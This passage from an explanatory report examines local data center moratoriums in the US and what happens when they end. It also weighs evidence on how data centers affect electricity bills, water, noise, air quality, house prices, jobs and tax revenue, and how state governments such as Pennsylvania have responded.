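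Opponents then suspended the ordinance by collecting 755 valid signatures for a referendum, more than the 600 they needed, according to Baldori Law. The council could have let residents vote on the ordinance in November, but in March it voted 4–2 to repeal it, according to FOX 47 News' *Mason City Council repeals data center ordinance, future regulation unclear*. Any new proposal would fall under the older industrial rules that the city had considered too weak.

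Many of the residents probably saw the M-3 district as an invitation to developers, because it created a specific way to build a data center. But repealing the district left the city with weaker rules and didn't ban data centers. Mason could have avoided part of the problem by keeping the moratorium until the deadline for a referendum petition had passed.

### What happens when a pause ends

No published study appears to track how data center pauses end. Bommarito's website groups replaced, rescinded and expired measures together, so it doesn't show how many led to rules. News reports and government records show what happened to individual pauses. The table covers 16 local pauses that a government had extended, replaced or ended by early December 2026.

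| Outcome | Places |
|---|---|
| Extended at least once | Oakley, California; Bulloch, Cherokee, Cobb and DeKalb counties, Georgia; Reno, Nevada; Charlotte and Hillsborough, North Carolina; Edmond and Oklahoma City, Oklahoma; Hood River, Oregon |
| Led to a permanent ban | Coachella and Monterey Park, California; Groton, Connecticut (above a size limit) |
| Led to rules that allowed data centers | Mason, Michigan, which later repealed them |
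| Repealed after a lawsuit | Hill County, Texas |

Eleven of the 16 were extended, but the 16 aren't a representative sample. Extensions and bans attract more news coverage than a township's adoption of new rules on time. Some pauses may also have expired without a vote.

Governments often underestimate how long it takes to write rules. Tucson's leaders ordered a draft on August 6, 2025 and adopted the rules 6–1 on August 5, 2026, according to the City of Tucson's *Regulations for Large-Scale Data Centers* (2026). At that pace, a city would need all of a one-year moratorium. Bommarito advises governments to start drafting no later than halfway through a moratorium. If it lasts six months, that would leave only three months for drafting, hearings and votes.

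Hillsboro, Oregon, adopted a 120-day pause in July and scheduled votes on definitions and permitted locations for the fall, according to the City of Hillsboro. It planned to add design standards in 2027. The pause was due to end before then, on November 24, unless the council extended it. In September, the council in the city of Ypsilanti, Michigan, gave initial approval to extending its moratorium by 60 days so that it could finish its zoning work (The Eastern Echo's *Ypsilanti City Council continues data center moratorium discussion* (2026)).

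In June 2026, Reno's city council extended a recent pause on data centers to August 31, 2027, or until the city adopts adequate rules. The council had earlier voted against writing data center standards and approved a data center a month later. Council member Naomi Duerr wanted the rules to be comprehensive, and council member Reese, who proposed the extension, denied that it was a delay tactic, Missoula Current reported.

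Calls for a moratorium can continue after a local government adopts data center rules. Little Rock, Arkansas, adopted data center standards on June 2, 2026, and later drafted a moratorium as an amendment to them.

### Can strict rules amount to a ban?

Critics argue that a government can use strict rules to keep out data centers without openly banning them. The Tucson commenter gave large setbacks as an example. If homes stood along every side of a square site, a 200-foot setback alone would take up about 4 acres. A 1,500-foot setback would take up about 207 acres, more than most cities have in one piece. Few sites have homes on every side, so the actual effect depends on where the homes are. A council can measure that effect by counting the parcels where a data center could still comply.

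Some advocates want rules to have this effect. Local Progress, a network of local elected officials, published *No Buildout for Billionaires* (2026), a guide to "stopping, slowing, and restricting" data centers. It recommends replacing "rubber-stamp approvals with rigorous standards". A developer could cite such a guide in court if a council copied its standards without studying local conditions.

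Supporters of the rules reply that large industrial projects normally have to meet conditions. One Anchorage Assembly member said the aim was to keep residents from being surprised by an industrial neighbor that nobody had reviewed, not to block economic development. Oklahoma City approved Beltline's campus under strict terms, so such terms don't always stop a project.

The criticism is strongest where no site can meet the standards, or where a standard has little to do with noise, water or another local problem. Even then, the rules may be lawful in a state that lets towns ban data centers outright.

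In October 2026, the planning commission in Sitka, Alaska, voted 4–0 to recommend banning data centers in every zone rather than allowing them by conditional permit, according to Alaska News' *Sitka planners recommend banning data centers in every zone, not by permit* (2026). Daily Sitka Sentinel's *Planners Vote Down Data Centers for Now* (2026) describes the aim as keeping them out until the city has proper protections. The ban would work like a moratorium with no end date if Sitka's elected Assembly agrees to it.

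## Do data centers raise other people's electricity bills?

A data center can raise or lower its neighbors' electricity bills, depending on whether it pays less or more than it adds to the cost of the grid. Before 2025, the effect on the average American household was probably small. Since then, data centers have added billions of dollars to costs in PJM, the regional grid that serves 13 Mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states and the District of Columbia.

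### How the cost reaches a household

A utility's rates cover what it spends on power plants, lines, fuel and purchased electricity, plus a return for its investors. State regulators review the total and divide it among groups of customers, mainly by how much electricity each group uses and how much it needs at peak times. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (Beer, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a study by the consulting firm E3, describes this process. The Data Center Coalition paid for the study.

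A large new customer can increase other people's bills in several ways:

- The utility may need new power plants, which can cost more than its older ones. Gas turbines, for example, are expensive because manufacturers have a backlog of orders.
- The region may need more transmission lines. A data center can pay for the equipment that serves only its own site, but customers across the region share the cost of the main lines.
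- Wholesale electricity gets more expensive. Grid operators run the cheapest plants first, and the most expensive plant they need sets the price for all of them.
- Some regions hold auctions to make sure they have enough power plants for peak demand. More demand pushes up the auction price.
- Gas-fired plants burn more fuel, which can raise the price of natural gas.
- The utility may build for a project that never opens, or that closes early. Other customers then pay for equipment nobody needs, which utilities call a stranded investment.

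Data centers have probably had only a small effect on natural gas prices so far. They accounted for about 2 percent of American gas use in 2024, including the gas that power plants burned for them, according to *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026). Watten, Bistline and Blanford argue that a world market for gas limited the effect on prices. But they say the 2026 blockade of the Strait of Hormuz has pushed American gas exports to their limit, so domestic demand may now affect prices more.

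A large customer can also lower other customers' bills. Much of a utility's spending is fixed, because poles, lines and power plants cost about the same whether customers use them fully or not. A data center buys electricity day and night. If the grid has room for it, its payments cover part of those fixed costs, leaving less for other customers to pay.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a utility sells 10 million megawatt-hours a year for $1.2 billion, or 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. A household using the national average of 10,566 kilowatt-hours a year pays $1,268. Then a 300 MW data center opens and runs all year. It buys about 2.6 million megawatt-hours for $240 million, or roughly 9 cents per kilowatt-hour.

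| | The grid has spare capacity | The utility must build a plant and lines |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of serving the data center | $180 million | $320 million |
| What the data center pays | $240 million | $240 million |
| What other customers must pay in total | $1.14 billion | $1.28 billion |
| Their average rate | 11.4 cents | 12.8 cents |
| The household's yearly bill | $1,205 | $1,352 |

The household saves $63 a year in the first case and pays $84 more in the second. In both cases the data center pays a lower rate than the household, so a low rate alone doesn't prove that other customers are subsidizing it.

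The saving also depends on how regulators set rates. Burgess (2026), in *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?*, argues that some utilities are trying to combine their updated costs with older, lower sales figures. That would keep rates high even though the utilities were selling more electricity.

### Capacity auctions in PJM

PJM pays power plant owners to keep their plants available when demand peaks. It buys this commitment, called capacity, in auctions normally held three years ahead. It aims to buy enough to cover its forecast of peak demand plus a reserve. When the forecast grows faster than the supply of power plants, the price rises for everyone, including households whose use hasn't changed.

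The price in PJM's capacity market was $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year beginning in June 2024. It rose to $269.92 the next year, and the three auctions since then ended between $325 and $333.44, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). A temporary cap kept those three prices from going higher. The market's independent monitor estimated that the auction for 2027–28 would have cost $9.9 billion more without the cap, Utility Dive reported.

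Joseph Bowring, who heads the monitoring firm, attributes $6.3 billion, or 38 percent, of the $16.4 billion cost of the July 2026 auction to data centers. He puts their share of the cost of the last four auctions at $29.4 billion, or 46 percent, according to Utility Dive. The firm estimates these shares by recalculating the auction results with different assumptions about demand.

Much of this money is for data centers that don't exist yet. In the auction for 2027–28, about $6.2 billion of the cost came from facilities that developers hadn't built but might open in time, according to Energy Central's *Data centers were 40% of PJM capacity costs in last auction*. If some of them never open, customers will have paid for capacity they didn't need. Customers also won't start paying the price from the July 2026 auction until June 2028.

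By Michigan Public's figures, a home draws about 1.5 kilowatts on a summer day. By a rough calculation, capacity for that home costs about $178 a year at $325 per megawatt per day, compared with $16 at the 2024 price. If data centers account for 38 percent of the $178, their share is about $68 a year, or less than $6 a month.

Many households will pay less than that. PJM (2026) explains that the $16.4 billion total overstates what customers owe because some utilities own power plants or have long-term contracts that protect them from the auction price. Capacity for data centers is also only a small part of a bill. According to Penn State, energy costs contributed more than capacity to the rise in PJM's wholesale costs between early 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Data centers raise energy costs too, but so do fuel prices and other factors.

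Even the industry-funded study by Beer and colleagues attributes about half of the first big jump in PJM's capacity price to growing demand, mainly from data centers. It attributes the rest to changes in the auction's rules, retiring power plants and other causes. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* attributes the 6,517 MW shortfall against its 2027–28 reliability target to both data centers and supply chain problems.

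### What happened to retail prices

Retail prices, which households pay, show less of an effect. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center, compared states from 2019 to 2024. Inflation-adjusted prices fell in the states where electricity demand grew most and generally rose where demand shrank, according to the American Public Power Association.

The laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle extended the comparison to 2025. The pattern generally held except in PJM, according to Beer and colleagues, and states such as North Dakota, New Mexico and Nebraska had both fast growth in business demand and lower prices.

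This correlation doesn't show that data centers lowered prices. Developers look for cheap electricity, and prices also rise for unrelated reasons. California's average price rose nearly 40 percent between 2021 and 2024, largely because of wildfire costs. *Impact of Data Center Load Growth on Retail Electricity Prices* (Wiser, 2025), a presentation of the Berkeley research, concluded that the effect "could go either way".

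Watten and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of data centers on electricity prices using a 1947 federal plan for interstate highways. Most of the team works at the Electric Power Research Institute, which gets much of its money from utilities. Fiber-optic cables tend to follow the highways, and data centers need the cables, so states with more planned highway miles later got more data centers. Watten and colleagues argue that the plan shouldn't affect today's electricity prices in other ways, once they adjust for each state's population and economic output.

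The paper estimates that a 10 percent increase in data center capacity lowered residential rates by about 0.4 percent between 2015 and 2024. It also calculates that data center growth from 2019 to 2024 lowered the average customer's rates by 6 percent, but that calculation uses the estimate for the full ten years. The paper's separate estimate for 2019 to 2024 is half as large, which would make the reduction about 3 percent.

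The reduction also almost disappears when Watten and colleagues compare each state with itself over time. Highways attract factories and warehouses too, and their electricity use could lower rates in the same way, but the main estimate doesn't adjust for it. The study is better evidence that data centers didn't raise average state rates before 2025 than that they lowered them much.

County-level studies have found that electricity prices rose after data centers opened. Daniel Yue of Georgia Tech and Yiyang Zeng compared price changes in counties where a data center opened with those in counties without one. In places where few counties share a utility, residential prices rose by 3.6 percent and industrial prices by 6.6 percent, according to Beer and colleagues' summary. The typical data center in the study drew 10 MW, so the result may not apply to a 300 MW campus.

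*Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) also found higher electricity prices in counties where data centers grew between 1995 and 2020. The effect was no longer statistically significant in comparisons of counties within the same state. The first result may have come from other differences between states. But if a utility spreads its costs across most of a state, comparing counties within that state would miss a real increase.

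An MIT paper estimates that data centers raised U.S. residential electricity rates by 2.1 percent (EconoTimes, *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%*, October 2026). At the July 2026 average price of 18.31 cents per kilowatt-hour, an increase of that size would cost the average household about $40 a year.

### Do other customers subsidize data centers?

Beer and colleagues say there is no quantitative evidence that other customers have subsidized data centers. Their strongest example is Virginia, where a study by E3 for the state legislature's audit commission found that data centers were paying their proportional share of the costs of power plants and lines. In a study for Amazon, E3 found that data centers in four utility territories each brought in an average of $3.4 million more than they cost to serve. If a utility passed all of that on to a million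 customers, each customer would save $3.40 a year.

Beer and colleagues' conclusion depends on their definition of a subsidy, which is a cost that one customer causes and another pays. They don't count it as a subsidy when data centers push up the price of electricity for every customer, even though household bills rise. E3 also warned in its Virginia study that fast growth was unlikely to lower rates soon unless utilities built plants and lines in advance.

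Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University published a less favorable estimate in November 2026, six months after the industry's study. They examined four large American grids and about 4,000 existing and proposed data centers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Cornell Study* (2026), data center growth added $8.25 billion in grid infrastructure costs in 2025, of which data centers paid $3.12 billion. Residents paid most of the other $5.13 billion. CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026) reported that lower-income rural households paid a disproportionate share.

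Feng and You also estimate that data centers raised wholesale prices by nearly 17 percent around Dallas and Fort Worth in 2025. Yet Texas has had some of the country's smallest retail price increases. Both can be true because wholesale electricity is only one part of a retail bill, and many customers have contracts that delay the effect of a price change.

### Why the estimates differ

| Source | Place and period | What it measures | Result |
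|---|---|---|---|
| PJM's market monitor, via Utility Dive | PJM, last four auctions | Wholesale capacity costs | Data centers account for 46 percent |
| Berkeley Lab, via the American Public Power Association | US states, 2019–2024 | Retail prices after inflation | Lower where demand grew most |
| Watten and colleagues | US states, 2015–2024 | Residential rates | Slightly lower |
| Yue and Zeng, via Beer and colleagues | US counties, 2010–2024 | Residential prices | 3.6 percent higher in some counties |
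| Alvarez and colleagues | US counties, 1995–2020 | Average retail prices | Higher, but not clearly so within states |
| Feng and You, via Bot Mutiny | Four grids, 2025 | Grid infrastructure costs | Data centers paid 38 percent of what they added |

The favorable results come mostly from years when data centers were smaller and many grids had spare capacity. American electricity demand fell slightly from 2014 to 2020, so utilities could serve new customers without building much, as in the first case of the worked example. PJM's recent auctions look more like the second case, because demand is growing faster than companies can build power plants.

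The results also depend on the period studied. Over several years, utilities and power companies respond to higher demand by building plants, which can bring prices down again. Watten and colleagues' ten-year comparison includes that response, unlike an auction held during a shortage. They caution that the shortage of turbines and transformers, tariffs on solar panels and stalled federal approvals for wind and solar projects could reverse the effect they found.

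*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models the effect in Texas of 371 announced projects that would need 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. In one representative case, residential costs rise by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $173 a year for an average American household. Higher wholesale prices cause 68 percent of the increase and transmission charges cause the rest.

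When the model allowed new gas plants near the data centers, the increase fell to 0.92 cents. When data centers didn't help pay for shared transmission, it rose to 1.87 cents. All of these figures assume that developers build everything they have announced, and many won't.

### Can special rates protect other customers?

Large-load tariffs, like those in Seattle and Colorado Springs, set special rates and terms for very large customers. Utilities have introduced at least 38 of them since 2018, including 30 in 2025 and 2026, according to Beer and colleagues.

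Michigan's terms for the utility Consumers Energy focus on stranded investment. A large data center must sign a 15-year contract and pay for at least 80 percent of the capacity it reserves, even if it uses less. It also owes an exit fee if it ends the contract early.

Such terms affect how much other customers pay if a company cancels. In the second case of the worked example, suppose the new plant and lines account for $200 million of the $320 million yearly cost. If the utility builds them and the company then cancels and owes nothing, each household pays about $211 more a year. If the company has to keep paying 80 percent of that cost, each household pays about $42 more. But a gas plant can last 30 years or longer, so other customers could still have to pay for it after a 15-year contract ends.

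There is little evidence yet on how well large-load tariffs work. Most are less than two years old, and few were in effect when a large project failed. Beer and colleagues acknowledge that many of the protections are untested at scale. They also cite a forecast that newly approved data center contracts will lower residential costs in Michigan by 8 percent, but those savings depend on the data centers opening and using the power they reserved.

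A tariff also can't stop a data center from raising prices in a regional market. In March 2026, Google, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from the cost of their data centers. Bowring says the companies can't keep that pledge under PJM's current rules, because everyone buys capacity in the same auction. He proposes that data centers bring their own power plants or buy capacity in a separate auction under 15-year contracts. Other customers would then no longer pay for data centers that might never open.

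### Can a local pause lower bills?

Residents of the PJM grid region have good reason to complain that data centers raise their bills, although other costs explain much of the recent increase. Residents of states with spare capacity and utilities that own their power plants have had less reason to complain so far. That could change if utilities have to build quickly, or if they build for data centers that never open.

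A single local pause will rarely change how data centers affect electricity bills. Utilities that serve many counties generally charge households the same rates throughout a state, and PJM's auctions cover a much larger area. A developer blocked by a pause in an Ohio township can build in the next county or in Pennsylvania and add the same demand to the same market.

Even if the developer gave up, the effect on capacity prices would be tiny. A 300 MW project would be about 0.2 percent of the 138,318 MW bought in the July 2026 auction. PJM was thousands of megawatts short and the price was at its cap, so removing one such project would almost certainly have left the price unchanged.

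A pause can affect bills more where a city-owned utility or small cooperative serves the area, because fewer customers share the cost of new equipment. Those customers would also share any savings, so a pause could cost them money if the grid has spare capacity and the data center would pay more than it costs to serve.

Hundreds of pauses together could reduce the demand that grid operators expect, and therefore how much capacity they buy. But PJM has already held its main auctions for the period through May 2029, so its customers would have to wait years for most of the benefit.

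## What do data centers do to water, noise, air and local budgets?

The evidence for some of the residents' other complaints is much stronger than for the rest. Finished data centers employ few people, and gas turbines in Mississippi have measurably polluted the air over Memphis. A data center's water use and the noise its neighbors hear depend heavily on its cooling system and its distance from homes. Warnings that data centers will drain a whole state's water or wreck house prices are usually overstated.

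### Water for cooling

*Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how data centers remove heat from their servers in two stages. First, air or a closed loop of liquid carries the heat away from the servers without using up water. Then the building releases the heat outdoors. A cooling tower does this by evaporating water. A dry cooler blows outside air over sealed pipes, much like a car radiator, and uses no water.

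A developer's promise of "closed-loop" cooling may apply only to the first stage of cooling. One technology company is building a data center that recirculates the same water past its servers in a closed loop, but it has also reserved 8 million gallons per day for evaporative cooling on the hottest days. To find out how much water a project needs, a council therefore has to ask how the heat leaves the building.

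Cooling a data center with less water usually takes more electricity. Companies report that water-cooled data centers can use 25 to 35 percent less power than air-cooled ones, especially in summer. At those rates, a campus that draws 100 MW on a hot afternoon with evaporative cooling would draw about 133 to 154 MW without it. The difference over a whole year is smaller. At one company's two sites in Nevada, the one that mostly avoids evaporation used 6 to 10 percent more electricity for the same amount of computing. A county that requires dry cooling protects its water supply but increases electricity demand when the grid is most strained.

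### The hottest day of the year

For a small water system, the main problem is a data center's peak daily demand, which annual totals can hide. Some data centers evaporate water on only a few hot days, so they use little over the year, but a utility has to build its pipes and treatment plant for the day of highest demand, when homes and gardens also need the most water. Han and colleagues find that a data center often uses six times as much water on its peak day as on an average day, and sometimes more than ten times as much.

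With evaporative cooling, 100 MW of computing equipment needs roughly 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons of water on a peak day, and more in a hot climate. In the most recent national survey of spare treatment capacity, from 2006, water systems serving 10,001 to 50,000 people had an average of 0.84 million gallons a day to spare.

A Wisconsin town had less than 2 million gallons a day of spare water capacity when a developer asked for 1.2 million. The request led to upgrades that cost the developer more than $100 million. Early reports said the water was for cooling, but the developer later said it was for fighting fires. If it was for cooling, and 1.2 million gallons was the peak daily use and six times the average, the data center would use about 73 million gallons a year.

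A farmer who puts an inch of water a week on 300 acres also uses about 1.2 million gallons a day (mgd). But farmers usually pump untreated water from a well or river, while most data centers take drinking water from the public system. A data center planned in a Virginia town could need up to 8 mgd, reportedly as much as 30 times what the town's largest current customer, a beverage bottler, uses. Another developer requested 6 mgd in Newton County, Georgia, which could have used up the county's surplus, and a representative of the water authority said it didn't have the water.

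Data centers also evaporate about 75 percent of the water they use, compared with 12 percent for other users of public water systems. That is why the two projects in Ypsilanti would send much less water to the sewage plant than they took in.

The industry's reply is stronger at the state level. Virginia's legislative audit commission (JLARC) found in 2024 that 83 percent of the state's data centers used no more water than an average large office building. The whole industry accounted for less than 0.5 percent of the state's water withdrawals, according to *Data Centers in Virginia* (2026), a policy brief from GMU CARE at George Mason University. Han and colleagues project that, without efficiency gains, data centers could take 0.6 to 1.1 percent of the water that public systems withdraw nationwide in 2030. State and national shares are of little use in judging whether a town of 15,000 can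 supply one large campus in July.

Generating a data center's electricity typically takes more water than cooling its servers, although most of that water isn't drinkable and the power plant may be in another river basin. Dry cooling uses less water at the data center but more electricity, so it shifts some of the water use to power plants.

Alvarez and colleagues found in a revised version of their county study that public water withdrawals rose and stayed higher in counties where data centers grew. The increase may include water for new businesses and residents as well as the data centers.

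### Noise at the property line

Most of the everyday noise comes from cooling. Fans pull air through the building and push it out through the roof, and the compressors in chillers add a steady hum. The Tanner Way complex, near Manassas, Virginia, has 424 rooftop exhaust fans, according to Prince William County's *Noise Ordinance Update* (2025). Backup generators are louder, but at a site with grid power they run only during tests and outages.

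Two equally loud sources together measure 3 decibels more than one alone, and people hear a drop of 10 decibels as roughly half the volume. In the county's example, a neighborhood has a background level of 40 dBA, and a new data center as loud as that background raises the level to 43. A second data center that matches the new level raises it to 46, and a third that does the same raises it to 49. A county that reviews each building separately could miss most of that increase.

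Business groups point out that these levels are fairly low. NC Chamber's *Cutting Through the Noise on Data Centers* (2026) cites JLARC's finding that data centers that drew complaints typically produced 40 to 59 decibels. That is no louder than normal conversation, and federal workplace rules treat prolonged noise as harmful to hearing only at 85 decibels or above.

Residents mostly complain that the hum keeps them awake, which the workplace figure does not cover. Prince William County's draft nighttime limit for continuous noise near homes was 43 dBA, which most of JLARC's range would have exceeded. Readings in dBA also understate a low-pitched hum.

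### Great Oak, Virginia

Great Oak, a subdivision in Prince William County, is about 600 feet from a cluster of Amazon data centers. Its residents have complained since 2022 of a constant low noise that disturbs their sleep and shakes their homes. Potomac Local's *Data Center Noise Still Shakes Homes in Great Oak* (2025) reports that Amazon replaced rooftop fans and added sound-absorbing covers in 2024, which lowered the noise by about 10 decibels. A former head of the homeowners' association estimated that the work cost $40 million, which Amazon hasn't confirmed. Some residents said the changes brought new vibrations that rattled objects in their houses.

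The county hired an acoustical engineer, David Nelson, who measured noise at four addresses over several days in April 2025. Nelson (2025) reports in *Great Oaks Sound Monitoring* that the noise exceeded the draft limits at night, but that most of it rose and fell with the commute, as traffic noise does. The data centers seemed to add 2 to 4 decibels at low frequencies. A continuous tone at 55 hertz averaged 51 decibels outdoors and an estimated 39 indoors, where people would probably hear it and might find it annoying. Nelson thought indoor levels should be tolerable and suggested that years of louder noise had made residents more sensitive to the remaining noise.

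The strongest tone, at 90 hertz, reached the 60s and 70s in decibels early on weekday mornings, far above the draft limit. Its source is uncertain. Nelson had been told that it came from a train yard, but the county's March presentation listed a 90-hertz tone in its notes on data center noise at Great Oak.

Later tests did show noise violations at Great Oak, according to the July 2025 minutes in Prince William County's *Data Center Ordinance Advisory Group* (2025). The minutes don't give the measured levels, so it isn't clear how serious the violations were. The county adopted a revised noise ordinance in October 2025.

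Great Oak shows that noise complaints are hard to prove even with professional equipment, and that better fans and covers can remove much of the noise. Developers would probably rather pay for these changes before construction than after.

### Diesel generators and distant power plants

A data center on the grid causes most of its air pollution elsewhere, at the power plants that supply it. Muller (2026) estimates in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* that the electricity used by about 2,800 data centers caused roughly $25 billion of damage in 2025. That figure includes harm from both air pollution and greenhouse gases, so most of it doesn't fall on the data centers' neighbors.

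Neighbors breathe the exhaust from backup generators, most of which burn diesel. The exhaust contains nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog and fine particles. *Air Quality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions Assessment of Data Centers in Texas* (2025) estimates that ten 2.5 MW generators, each tested for 100 hours a year, emit about 12 metric tons of nitrogen oxides annually. If each were tested for only half an hour a month, the ten would emit about 0.7 metric tons a year.

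### The turbines in Southaven, Mississippi

Gas turbines that run all day are a much bigger source of air pollution. In Southaven, just south of Memphis, they power Colossus 2, a data center owned by Elon Musk's AI company xAI (now SpaceXAI). The fleet grew from its first units in August 2025 to about 1.8 gigawatts by July 2026. Because the turbines sit on flatbed trailers, Mississippi's regulators treat them as mobile and let the company run them for up to a year without an air permit, according to Canary Media's *Elon Musk’s xAI adds more unpermitted gas generators for data centers*.

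*Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used satellite data to compare nitrogen dioxide levels within 5 kilometers of the turbines with those in similar places 10 to 20 kilometers away. From April to July 2026, the local excess was larger than it had been on the same days and hours in the previous two years. The increase equaled about half of the earlier average level near the site and was the most unusual among 656 urban locations in the country.

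Several findings suggest that the turbines caused the increase. It grew as the company added turbines, extended downwind, and also appeared in a second satellite's data. Two nearby power plants emitted somewhat more than before, but Qiang and colleagues calculate that the plants would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did to explain the change.

About 116,000 people live in the area with the largest increase. Two-thirds of them live across the state line in Tennessee, and three-quarters are Black. Their exact exposure at ground level is unknown, because satellites measure the gas in the whole column of air and the nearest official monitor for it is about 25 kilometers away.

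The health estimate is less certain than the satellite measurements. Qiang and colleagues estimated emissions from the list of turbines and how often they ran, then modeled how the pollution would spread. They estimated about 4.4 premature deaths a year, more than 80 percent of them outside Mississippi. A different estimate of how deadly fine particles are nearly doubles the figure to 8.5. Neither number includes deaths from ozone or from the particles the turbines emit directly. Earthjustice, which represents opponents of the project in court, says the unpermitted turbines could emit up to 180 tons of those particles a year.

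The fleet emits about 1,900 metric tons of nitrogen oxides a year, roughly 160 times the Texas estimate for ten diesel generators and about five times the limit in the permit for a permanent gas plant at the same site. That permit requires selective catalytic reduction, which removes most nitrogen oxides from exhaust. Most of the temporary turbines don't have it, and those turbines produced 78 percent of the fleet's electricity and 98 percent of its nitrogen oxides.

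Qiang and colleagues find that the device's health benefits exceed its cost over 30 years on a new turbine, but not over one temporary stay at a single site. A company that moves turbines from site to site can therefore keep avoiding the device, even though it would be worth installing over the turbine's life.

Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, defends the turbines, writing that the company's $20 billion investment would create thousands of jobs and keep other customers' electricity rates from rising, according to Our Tupelo's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit*. The company says it needs the turbines only until the permanent plant is finished in early 2027. That would limit how long the pollution lasts, but the permanent plant's permit shows that cleaner equipment was available.

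### House prices

Findings on house prices differ partly because studies compare different places. *Home Prices Are Higher When the House Is Near a Data Center* (Schar School of Policy and Government, 2025) describes an analysis of 2023 sales in Northern Virginia, where homes closer to data centers sold for more. This doesn't show that the data centers raised prices, because developers choose places with good roads, reliable utilities and nearby jobs, which home buyers also want.

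A better method is to follow prices before and after a data center opens. In a Princeton thesis, *The Effect of Data Center Development on Local Housing Prices and Rents*, Liu (2026) did this in Virginia and Texas, comparing homes within 1.5 miles of a data center with homes 5 to 10 miles away. Liu found no clear effect on average, but prices fell by 1.3 to 1.8 percent near mid-size and large data centers, or $5,200 to $7,200 on a $400,000 house. Rents near the larger sites fell by a similar percentage.

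Another study found a larger drop in home prices near hyperscale data centers, 6.8 percent, which faded beyond about 14 kilometers, according to The Close's *New Research Offers Mixed Findings on Data Centers and Home Values* (2026). If prices fall that far away, some of Liu's comparison homes were affected too, and Liu's estimate is too small. Noise can't explain the whole effect, because nobody can hear the fans from 14 kilometers away.

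Other research finds little or no loss in home prices. Bisnow's *Reports Find Data Centers Don't Lower Nearby Home Prices, Despite Widespread Concern* cites a report on a proposed project near Indianapolis, which found no significant price difference for homes within 1.5 miles of four large data centers in Indiana. The listings company Realtor.com found that sale prices rose 1 percent in the first year after construction, but the increase disappeared by the second, according to Atlanta Agent Magazine's *Is the data center boom affecting residential real estate?*.

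Home prices tend to rise across the county as a whole, by 2 to 5 percent according to Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*, a summary of research by Dany Bahar and Greg Wright. The county average can rise while the houses nearest the site lose value, so both sides in a zoning hearing can cite a real study. The evidence best supports a small loss close to large sites, and possibly a bigger one near hyperscale campuses.

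### Jobs

In Virginia, a data center site can have up to 1,500 construction workers during the 12 to 18 months it takes to put up a building. A typical finished building of 250,000 square feet employs about 50 people, roughly half of whom work for contractors. JLARC found that the industry supported 74,000 jobs a year in the state, including 59,000 in construction.

Bommarito's range of 50 to 150 permanent jobs for a hyperscale data center is consistent with these figures, though a campus with several buildings could employ more. Bahar and Wright estimate that a county's first large data center adds roughly 100 to 200 jobs and doesn't change wages. They compared places where data centers opened with places where developers had announced one and then canceled it. A comparison with all other counties could overstate the effect, because counties that attract data centers were already growing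 faster.

Higher estimates still circulate. Straight Arrow's *What satellite images of the night sky say about the economic impact* reports that Bahar and Wright found increases of 4 to 5 percent in total private employment and 3 to 4 percent in wages, but they have since revised those results with a larger sample. The article also cites Yue and Zeng's estimate that county employment rises by about 3.5 percent, though faster growth before the data centers opened could explain part of that increase.

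### Taxes and subsidies

The best financial argument for a data center is the property tax it pays. The buildings and servers are worth a great deal, and a site with 50 workers adds few children to local schools. How much a county receives depends on what property it taxes and which taxes it has agreed to waive.

A hypothetical 100 MW campus would be worth $3.8 billion at the cost per megawatt that Epoch AI estimates for the Vineland data center. In this example, servers make up 60 percent of the value and the county's tax rate is 0.6 percent.

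| | Yearly property tax | Per megawatt |
|---|---|---|
| The county taxes everything at full value | $22.8 million | $228,000 |
| The county waives 70 percent of the tax | $6.8 million | $68,000 |
| The county taxes everything except the servers | $9.1 million | $91,000 |

The last row also shows what happens if the county does tax servers but they lose all their value and the company doesn't replace them. A county that budgets for a school based on the first year's revenue could then not have enough money to pay for it.

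States often exempt the servers from sales tax. Virginia's exemption cost about $2.7 billion over the ten fiscal years to 2024, and Brookings puts the cost at $1.6 billion in fiscal 2025. JLARC found that each dollar of waived tax brings the state about 48 cents in other revenue. By that measure, the net cost in fiscal 2025 was around $830 million. A county can still benefit, because it collects the property tax while the state bears much of the cost of the exemption.

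Virginia's data centers use roughly 5,000 MW, so the 2025 exemption was worth about $320,000 per megawatt. Since July 2026 the state has also taxed their electricity at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $96,000 a year for each megawatt running around the clock. The tax recovers less than a third of the exemption's value, or a little over half of its net cost.

Whether a subsidy changes a company's plans depends on the type of data center. Brookings reports that state incentives equal about 2 percent of construction investment in counties with hyperscale data centers, whose operators choose sites mainly for power, land and fiber-optic connections. Incentives equal 62 percent of construction investment in counties where data centers rent space to other businesses. Subsidies may matter more to the operators of these rental data centers, but the centers bring the smallest gains in employment.

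## How did state and federal governments respond?

Pennsylvania's courts don't let a town pause development while it rewrites its zoning, so residents asked the legislature for a statewide pause. On June 23, 2026, a large crowd filled the state capitol rotunda in Harrisburg to support a three-year moratorium, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Residents call for Pa. data center moratorium* (2026). Maine's legislature had passed a shorter pause that spring, but the governor vetoed it. New York's governor imposed one by executive order in July.

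### Pennsylvania

State lawmakers and the governor, Josh Shapiro, a Democrat, proposed very different measures in 2026.

| Measure | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Senate bill by Katie Muth, a Democrat | Pause data center development for three years | Not passed |
| HB 2533 | Pause "high impact" data centers (25 MW) for three years, order studies, and let municipalities prohibit data centers | Not passed |
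| HB 2650 | Write the governor's standards for data centers into law | Passed by the House in June; no Senate vote reported |
| Executive order of August 18 | Require local approval before state permits, among other terms | In force |
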